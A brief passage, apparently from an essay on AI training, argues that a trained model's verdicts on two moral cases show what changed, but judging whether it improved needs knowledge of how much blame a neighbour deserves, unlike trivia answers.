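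The trained model's verdicts on both cases would show which change had occurred. To know whether the change was an improvement, the developer would also need to know how much blame the neighbour deserves, which can't be looked up like the answers to Lamparth and colleagues' trivia questions.
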